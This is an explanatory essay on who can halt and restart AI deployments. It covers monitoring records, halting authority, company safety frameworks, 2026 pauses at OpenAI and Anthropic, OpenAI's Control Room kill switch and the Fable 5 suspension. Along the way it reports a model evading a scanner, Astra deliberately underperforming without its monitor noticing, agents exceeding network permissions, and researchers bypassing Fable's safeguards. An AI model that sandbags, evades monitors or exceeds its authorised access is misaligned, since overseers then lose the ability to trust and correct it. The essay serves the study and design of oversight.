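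Even data from real use may leave out important users. For privacy or technical reasons, Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, Codex users and conversations with attached files from their main study. The failure rates they report for ChatGPT may not apply to a company that connects the same model to its customer database.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The long-running model's intentions were easy to read because it explained plainly that it was evading a scanner. Astra's intentions are harder to read. Besides the decline in monitorability described earlier, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

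Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the model's reasoning unwritten. Whether this caused the decline in monitorability is disputed. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes safety experts' concern that researchers are now less able to tell whether the model is hiding something.

Harder-to-read reasoning also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra drew half as many flags as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the result would be the same if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's. A developer has to test the monitor separately on each model before comparing their flags.

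Records of actions help because they don't depend on what the model writes. In OpenAI's honeypot test, for example, the company could count attacks on the planted target directly. Williams and colleagues repeated some of their forecasts on public conversations with the models' reasoning hidden from the grading program. For failures such as deceiving the user, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring about familiar failures, but those models weren't trying to evade a monitor.

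### Who owns the data

At the telephone company, the auditors who count serious errors should also control the records. The product team needs to read them to repair the assistant, but it shouldn't be able to delete entries, change definitions or decide alone which flags were false. A team that expects to launch within days will find it easy to believe that the latest flags are false.

Even an impartial team may see only part of the problem. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff judged an alert about it in June. With a shared record, the on-call staff could have seen that agents had already used the internet without permission, which might have changed the decision. The telephone company should likewise let its fraud, security and complaints staff read the assistant's records, because each may recognise something the others would dismiss. The records contain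 customers' private details, so every reader should see only what the job requires.

When OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses a session, the user looks at what happened and may tell the model to continue. The user knows the task best and can clear a false alarm quickly, but also wants the task finished, so someone else should at least review a sample of these decisions.

Outside assessors have less reason than the developer to excuse what they find, provided they have enough access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo will have access to flagged behaviours and will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo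 to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. The limits matter most for failures that staff noticed but no monitor flagged, because an outsider may learn of those only by talking to the staff.

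## Who can stop a rollout, and who can overrule them

The telephone company's auditors control the records of what the assistant does, but that doesn't give them the authority to switch it off. Suppose an auditor discovers on a Friday evening, during the 1% stage, that the assistant has begun attaching bank accounts to the wrong customers. She can write a report, but the product manager who would have to act is on a train, and the assistant handles another 400 requests every hour. The company should have decided well in advance who could stop the assistant.

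### Four powers

A person "responsible for safety" may hold any of four powers, and a company that doesn't separate them can easily leave one out.

| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it at the telephone company |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Examine the evidence at a gate and recommend advancing, holding or going back | The heads of security and complaints |
| To veto | Keep a gate closed, even if everyone else wants to open it | The head of audit |
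| To stop at once | Send all requests back to the old program without asking anyone | Any auditor, duty engineer or complaints supervisor |
| To permit a restart | Let the assistant act on requests again after a stop | The head of audit, the head of fraud prevention and the product manager, who must all agree |

Advisers can see problems that the product team misses, but the team can ignore their advice. A veto is stronger if the launch has to wait for approval, as launches were supposed to wait for the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI. But a veto over the next expansion, which may be five weeks away, does nothing about harm at the current scale.

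The power to stop at once deals with that harm, but a manager who disagrees could switch the assistant back on ten minutes later, so someone also has to control the restart. Only the veto and the power to stop at once are *halting authority*, meaning their holders can stop a deployment without the consent of those who want it to proceed.

The power to halt a rollout and the power to resume it call for different people. A complaints supervisor on the night shift can see that something has gone badly wrong without knowing why. Judging whether engineers have fixed it requires understanding the cause, which may take days.

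### One to stop, several to restart

Suppose five people watch the assistant, and each has a 60% chance of noticing a real fault and acting on it. If any of them can stop the stage alone, the chance that it is stopped is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If three must agree, the chance falls to 68%.

Letting any one of the five stop the rollout leads to more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound system during a stage, the chance of an unnecessary stop in that stage is 23%. Requiring three to agree would cut it to about 0.1%. The telephone company accepts the false alarms because its old program is still running, but a hospital that had already dismissed the staff its system replaced might choose differently.

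For a restart, the company wants the opposite bias, so three people must agree. If each would wrongly approve a faulty system 20% of the time, all three would do so only 0.8% of the time. These figures assume that the three judge independently, which people often don't. If all three read the same summary from the product team, they may all make the same mistake, so the company asks each of them to examine the evidence and write down a view before they meet. The rule will also delay some good repairs. If each person approves a sound system 90% of the time on first reading, all three will approve it only 73% of the time.

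The company's second rule is that a launch stays on hold if a reviewer doesn't reply. Many organisations instead announce that a launch will go ahead on Friday unless someone objects by Thursday, so a reviewer who is ill that week counts as having approved it. But a reviewer who can block a launch by not answering never has to defend the decision, so the telephone company gives its reviewers five working days to reply in writing. If someone misses the deadline, the launch stays on hold and the board is told.

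Nobody who can stop the assistant reports to the product manager, because an engineer whose promotion depends on the launch will look for a reason to delay stopping it, especially in the middle of the night. The company also promises not to punish anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. People outside the product team know the system less well and will misread some signs, which is another reason to make a stop easy to reverse.

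The chief executive can overrule the head of audit at a gate. That weakens the veto, but an unlimited one would give too much power to someone who is blamed for errors but not for delay, and who could look prudent by refusing every gate indefinitely. To overrule her, the chief executive must write down which criterion the assistant failed to meet, why it should advance anyway, and who takes responsibility. The board receives this two working days before the gate opens and can reverse the decision. The chief executive can't overrule an emergency stop, and the assistant resumes only when the three people responsible for restarts agree.

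Recording the reason for an override lets people compare it with what happened afterwards, though it doesn't prevent a bad override. A chief executive who knows that the board will read the record may also hesitate to give a weak reason, such as that the advertising is already booked.

### How drug trials do it

In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company paying for the trial) don't know who is receiving the drug. This stops hope and money from influencing how anyone judges a patient's progress. But somebody has to look at the results while the trial is running, in case the drug is killing people.

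That job goes to a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and at least one statistician who don't work for the sponsor or treat patients in the trial. Before the first patient enrols, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out when the board will meet, what data it will see, and which statistical stopping boundaries it will use, such as Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's.

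A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team prepares the results for each treatment group. The board usually starts by discussing matters such as recruitment and missing data with the sponsor. The sponsor then leaves, and the board examines deaths and side effects by group. Afterwards it recommends that the trial continue, change, stop enrolling patients or end. If it recommends continuing, the board normally doesn't reveal the results, so the sponsor can't plan around them.

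The boundaries guide the board but don't replace its judgement. The board may let a trial continue past a boundary if the difference looks like an accident of who enrolled, or recommend stopping early because of an unexpected side effect. It has the flexibility that OpenAI's "holistic judgment" is meant to provide, but its members don't gain from the drug's success.

In 1989 the board monitoring a large American trial of heart-rhythm drugs recommended stopping two of them because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs widely in the belief that they saved lives. If the doctors most familiar with the drugs had made the decision, the trial might have run much longer.

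Monitoring boards in clinical trials can usually only advise. The sponsor, or a steering committee running the trial, makes the decision. Sponsors still tend to follow the advice, partly because if they don't, an ethics committee can withdraw its approval, a regulator can halt the trial, and doctors can refuse to enrol their patients. Sponsors also can't easily dispute evidence they haven't seen.

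If an AI developer copies only the board, and its leaders choose the advisers, see every result as it arrives and don't have to tell anyone outside when they reject the advice, the advisers can do little more than try to persuade them. To copy the arrangement more closely, the developer would give outside reviewers a written charter and the raw results, and would have to report any rejected recommendation to someone who could act on it.

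### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group only the first of the four powers. Before a covered launch, the group reads one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

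OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the group taking part, so the group can't "filibuster". There is good reason for this rule, because it lets the chief executive halt a dangerous launch without waiting for a meeting and prevents an indecisive group from blocking a harmless one for months. But it also lets the chief executive approve a launch before the group has answered.

The group isn't independent of the person it advises, either. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision on the group's behalf. A member who opposes an important launch may not be reappointed. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. That makes sense for a small, well-understood fault, but reviewers facing one they don't understand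 may need to recommend something very disruptive.

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision "where necessary", and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But its Preparedness Framework doesn't require the board to approve a launch beforehand, or expressly require leaders to tell the board when they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Reversing a decision after launch is enough for a hosted model but would come too late for published weights.

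Employees have a modest check on leadership. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could then find out if leadership launched a model against the group's advice, and could report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training runs is closer to a power to halt immediately, but it doesn't cover launches.

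OpenAI appears to have left these rules in place through November 2026, despite announcing a rewrite in August. It relied on the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes early guidelines for documenting safety during training and adds, "We're working on a framework to codify these practices." That framework may or may not be the promised rewrite. On 10 November the newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page concerned a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model, and community safety and protections for teenagers. None of them was a new version of the rules, and neither was the account of its three stages that OpenAI published on 18 November.

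### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the 2025 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, received the reports used to make those decisions. Changes to the policy required approval from the board, which had to consult the Trust first.

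Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 assigned approval of its response plans to internal councils. It gave three examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but did not specify which would make the final decision.

| Rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
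| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its ordinary authority over the company |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

Anthropic's arrangement gave a safety officer a share in the decision, which OpenAI's framework doesn't. If the officer and the other decision-maker both had to agree, the officer had something close to a veto. Google DeepMind's councils could also refuse approval, so they formally had more power than OpenAI's advisers. But if any of three councils might be responsible, an employee with an urgent concern may not know which one to call, and each council can assume that another is dealing with it.

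All three companies gave much more detail about who may approve a model than about who may stop one already in use or who must agree before it returns.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these policies comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on each of 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on a model of good risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

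Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
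| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap between what a typical company promises and what at least one company already does. The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three others scored above 0%. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

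These scores measure documents, and a company could behave better than its policy or ignore a good one. The researchers mostly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes partly from their own earlier work and borrows from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe. But inexperience is a better excuse for some gaps than for others. A company needs only one sentence to name the person who can veto a launch, but it may need years of research to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

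Vague commitments are also harder to enforce by law. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a developer has promised only to "consider" a pause, it will be hard to prove that it broke the promise. Unless the law also requires specific commitments, the threat of fines gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove them.

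### Whether the rule binds its author

A developer that writes its own framework can also change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for launches. Leadership can therefore either approve a model that misses the standard or lower the standard.

One clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival's careless release, so its safeguards can loosen without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes at other companies. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which prevents it from becoming the least protective developer but ties its minimum to whatever the rival does. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could lower its requirements to just above those of the least careful developer. The group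 might end up far less protective than it started, even though each member had always stayed safer than some other developer. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that measure risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI also lets rivals' behaviour influence ordinary launch decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already deployed. One more well-guarded model does add less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and OpenAI made a similar argument for GPT-2 in 2019. But OpenAI promised a public acknowledgement only when it formally adjusts its requirements. A reviewer could give a launch the benefit of the doubt because of a rival's model, and the public might never hear of it.

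In February 2026, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to report regularly on risk and publish its plans for improving safety.

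The main reason for the change is that a careful company that stops while its rivals continue may make things worse. The most advanced models would then come from people who worry less about safety, and the company would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still made a version of this argument in November, writing that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

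Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The obvious objection is that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to continue, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that case. A company with a long lead can pause more easily. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in December that some developers were weakening their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic at least announced and defended its change. If its leaders no longer intended to keep the pledge, removing it was more honest than leaving it in place.

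The argument that a developer who pauses will fall behind its rivals is stronger for training than for releases. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month loses customers and revenue, but it keeps the knowledge it gained from building the model, so its researchers don't fall behind as they would if training stopped. A company could therefore keep a firm rule against releasing a model with inadequate safeguards even if it thinks stopping training while rivals continue would be unwise.

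A rule also needs people to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Both sides might be describing the same reorganisation, since a company can spread a team's members across other departments and say that the work continues. Whatever the group is called, it matters for a launch whether enough people still have time to test each model and whether their leader can give the chief executive unwelcome news.

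### The stops that did occur

Both companies held models back in the autumn of 2026, although neither had published a rule that clearly required it.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October.

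The testers seem to have raised the problem, and someone with authority agreed with them before the launch. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified that person, so the chief executive, a designee or the board could have made the decision. It also hasn't published a limit on how often a model may exceed its authorised scope. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a misaligned model at this level of capability. The company could reasonably say that this rule obliged it to stop, but the wording is vague enough that it might also have allowed a launch.

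The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also came eight days after a model in training had got around OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI responded to that incident by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, and the halt was still in effect when the decision was made. Such a recent, embarrassing incident probably made the argument for caution easier to win, whereas a written criterion is meant to produce the same decision whether or not there has just been an incident.

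Anthropic gave its account on 30 November in an essay by Amodei, which described four separate measures that news reports sometimes conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei applies the six weeks to the pretraining (the first stage of training) of a model that doesn't yet exist.

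| What Anthropic did | Amodei's reason | Did an earlier criterion require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough for more capable models | Possibly, but he gave no pass mark or date for the standard |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening monitoring and controls | He named none |
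| Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment | No, because the company had only "recently decided" to raise its standard |
| Introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with research on more capable ones | It was a first step towards a speed limit on AI improving itself | No, this is a new rule for later models |

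Amodei wrote "we" when he described the first three decisions, without naming a person or committee. As chief executive, he presumably approved them. An outsider can't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer recommended them, whether the board discussed them, or whether anyone objected.

Of the four, the release pause is the closest to an advancement criterion in practice. Anthropic measured a safeguard, found that it fell short and kept the models back. Scripps News notes that the company had continued to launch models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, so the pause didn't stop all releases. The limit on internal use is also encouraging, because staff can lose a useful tool without any customer noticing, which leaves the company little publicity to gain.

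In the training delay, by contrast, Anthropic raised its standard, found that it didn't meet the new one and postponed the work. There is nothing improper about that, since the telephone company's rules also allow anyone to tighten a criterion at any time. But Amodei has described the condition for restarting only in general terms. He said Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide then how much progress is enough.

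One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay wasn't "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks refining them anyway. Another reader pointed to sacrifices that would be odd for a publicity exercise, such as moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the latest transfer involved more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, on top of dozens who had already moved. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

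Those efforts make it unlikely that the delay was empty, but they don't show that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. The company could settle this by letting an outside evaluator compare its earlier training schedule with how it used its computers during those weeks. Johnson reports that METR and other organisations already have "employee-like access" there, so this may be possible without publishing secrets.

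The delay was probably a significant setback for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace holds, a six-week delay now loses the company about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price has many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that the market would never tolerate a pause.

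Amodei also called for laws that would let regulators block dangerous models, which would help keep rivals from using Anthropic's caution against it. His own 14-day rule doesn't need such a law. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the rule as experimental and says it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". For two weeks after training, Anthropic won't use such a model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This hold takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem or win an argument, which is a real advantage over a decision made under pressure. The hold ends by default after two weeks, so anyone who wants to keep the model out of that research for longer will need the authority to extend it.

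## Carrying out a stop

The telephone company lets its duty engineer stop the assistant without asking anyone, but that permission is worth little if switching back takes a day. Until the stop takes effect, the assistant keeps making mistakes. The expected number of serious errors is

errors = requests per day × failure rate × (days to detect + days to decide + days to carry out)

Suppose an update has raised the assistant's true error rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's limit. The clerks are behind with their checking and take three days to notice. The people on duty spend a day arguing about whether the errors are real, and engineers need another day to switch back. This table shows what the fault costs at each stage:

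| Stage | Serious errors per day | Errors during a five-day delay | Longest delay that keeps errors to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic | 10 | 50 | 5 days |
| 10% of traffic | 100 | 500 | 12 hours |
| All traffic | 1,000 | 5,000 | 72 minutes |

A stop that is fast enough for one stage can be far too slow for the next, so the company should add a measured stopping time to its criteria for each gate. Even a 72-minute stop may be achievable. If eight clerks read the monitor's flags as they arrive, they would confirm about 37 serious errors in the first hour, compared with the four expected from an assistant at the limit. That leaves 12 minutes to decide and switch back, which is enough only if the decision doesn't require a meeting.

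The formula assumes a steady failure rate. If fraudsters have found a trick and are sharing it, the later days of a delay will bring more failures than the first.

Any of the three delays can be the longest. In July 2026, most of OpenAI's delay was in detection, because it took nine days to connect its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, detection was quick. CIOL reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert.

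That was five times the 30-minute limit that OpenAI sets for ruling out a false alarm. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which confused staff about whether it should have stopped at all. An automatic stop that fails can be worse than none, because people may wait for it or assume that nothing is wrong when it doesn't trigger.

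### Five ways to stop, and what each leaves behind

The telephone company's simplest option is to switch traffic back to the old program. OpenAI did the equivalent in July 2025, after engineers installed a faulty code change on a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some live services. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that engineers reversed the change and that the incident lasted 55 minutes. Users whose searches had failed could search again.

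Switching the assistant off would not correct the mistakes it had already made. After five days at full traffic, there would be 5,000 wrong changes among 5,000,000 requests. If checking each request took a minute, more than 2,000 clerks would need a week to find them all. The company could instead restore every value the assistant had overwritten, but that would undo up to 999 correct changes for each wrong one. At 1% of traffic, 21 clerks could check every request in a week. Keeping a stage small therefore also limits the repair work, which matters because a wrong bank account can go on causing wrong payments long after the assistant has stopped.

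Disabling one function is less disruptive. If all the errors involve bank details, the company can withdraw that function and let the assistant keep changing addresses. But it has to be sure that the fault affects nothing else and that the function is off, which someone should check by trying to use it. In October 2025 some OpenAI functions became "unexpectedly enabled" for businesses and schools that had switched them off, according to the status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025). Other functions went missing in the same incident, which lasted about 21 hours.

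Revoking an agent's permission to make changes still lets it read and answer. The revocation may leave a task half done, with an old address deleted and no new one saved. Engineers also have to cancel any credentials the agent has copied elsewhere and look for programs it has already started. A language model may not detect that its changes are failing, so the telephone company's assistant could go on telling customers that it had updated their records.

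Suspending a model stops everyone from using it, but the developer keeps the weights, so engineers can still reproduce the fault and the developer can bring the model back. Suspension mainly harms customers who have built their work around the model. They need a replacement, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

Deleting a suspended model adds little protection unless the developer fears that someone will steal it or put it back into service. Deletion also destroys evidence. If the telephone company deleted the faulty version of its assistant, engineers would have to work out the cause of the fault from logs alone.

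None of these methods can stop people from using copies of published weights, or retract information that a model has already made public. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, made its test results public.

### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

The telephone company rehearses the stop ten times during the 45-day stage at 1% of traffic. It varies the hour, doesn't warn the people on duty, and sometimes assigns the stop to someone who has never done one. Engineers measure the time from the order to the assistant's last change, then look for requests that neither system answered. A clerk also restores 100 test records from the saved values to learn how long a real repair would take. In one rehearsal, the company disables the duty engineer's login to see whether anyone else can find the switch.

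Even if the stop worked ten times out of ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the 95% standard used for the assistant's errors. The company therefore needs a second method that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If the traffic switch fails, a database engineer can revoke the assistant's permission to write to customer records.

The company also learns little from these rehearsals about stopping at full traffic. When the assistant gets 1% of requests, the old program is already handling the other 99% and can easily take back the rest. A year after the last gate, the old program may not have handled any requests for months. The company has to keep it ready for a million requests a day, keep enough clerks for the cases it can't handle, and occasionally switch everything back for an hour to test that the arrangement still works. This is expensive, and managers will want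 to cancel the old program's budget as soon as the assistant seems to work. If they do, they should admit that the company no longer has a rollback and ask whether the assistant's record justifies running without one.

Restarting also needs practice. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a circuit breaker, a software safety mechanism, paused the system that assigns computers to models. While that system was paused, other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

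A similar fault could do lasting damage at the telephone company. Suppose a customer asks to change her address on Monday, just as the assistant stops. She hears nothing, so she calls a clerk on Wednesday and gives a corrected address. If the assistant restarts on Thursday and works through its queue, it will overwrite the right address with the wrong one. The company should send everything in the queue to the old program before it restarts the assistant.

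### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models on 9 November 2026. Control Room, as the company calls it, works by refusing further output to a job that someone has stopped. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and returns an identifier.
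2. The job attaches this identifier whenever it requests output from a model.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it has, the model produces its output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and may keep requesting output, but the engine refuses.

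OpenAI enforces the stop in the engine because its research jobs come from many teams, change often and contain bugs. There are far fewer engines than jobs to secure, and one order covers every model and engine that a job is using. The stop also doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down, which is sensible when the job may involve an agent that has got around restrictions before.

A stop takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store that lets the system handle a huge number of permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds at full traffic, the telephone company's assistant would handle about 405 requests and, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, probably make no more than one serious error. Replacing the company's one-day switch with such a system would prevent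 about 1,000 errors. The other 4,000 would still happen during the four days the company spent detecting the fault and deciding what to do.

If Control Room fails, the engines deny every request until it is working again, which engineers call "failing closed". A model or an attacker therefore gains nothing by disabling the control system, but an ordinary bug could halt all of OpenAI's research. This tradeoff is reasonable for experiments because they can wait, but a hospital could not let its software fail closed unless staff had another way to treat patients. At the time of the announcement, this protection already covered frontier research, and The Insider reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

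If the monitor had used Control Room to order a stop when it raised its alert in September, the run would have ended about 13 minutes after the forbidden request. Control Room's faster switch would have saved very little time if the decision had still waited for staff who thought the run might be allowed to continue. OpenAI's monitors can now order stops themselves, depending on how serious the problem seems. The company hasn't published how often they have done so or how many of those stops were mistakes.

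Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program that an agent has already launched, because the job's code keeps running. Engineers would then need another way to kill the program.

Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says the systems that serve its customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down. CIOL found no independent tests of Control Room under different conditions and no outside assessment of whether a job could bypass it. OpenAI does search continuously for unauthorised engines that don't check for permission. An outside team could provide better evidence by starting harmless test jobs, ordering stops at random times and trying to obtain output afterwards.

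### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company, in a private letter, to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and that the order applied even to the company's own foreign staff.

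Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, even though the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. A developer that can't restrict access precisely may have to suspend it much more broadly than an order requires. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers had alternatives.

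The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, government researchers also agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

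Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back in service. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two sides' reasons. If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension probably prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. The government may still have been reasonable to act before it knew how far the technique reached, but that argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days.

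The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

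Anthropic separately promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless coding requests.

Apart from that 99%, the known terms are promises about conduct, with no test that an outsider could check. The figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of whether the next one will work. The models were brought back in a more careful order. Selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, four days before the government cleared Fable for the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, but its users were few and vetted.

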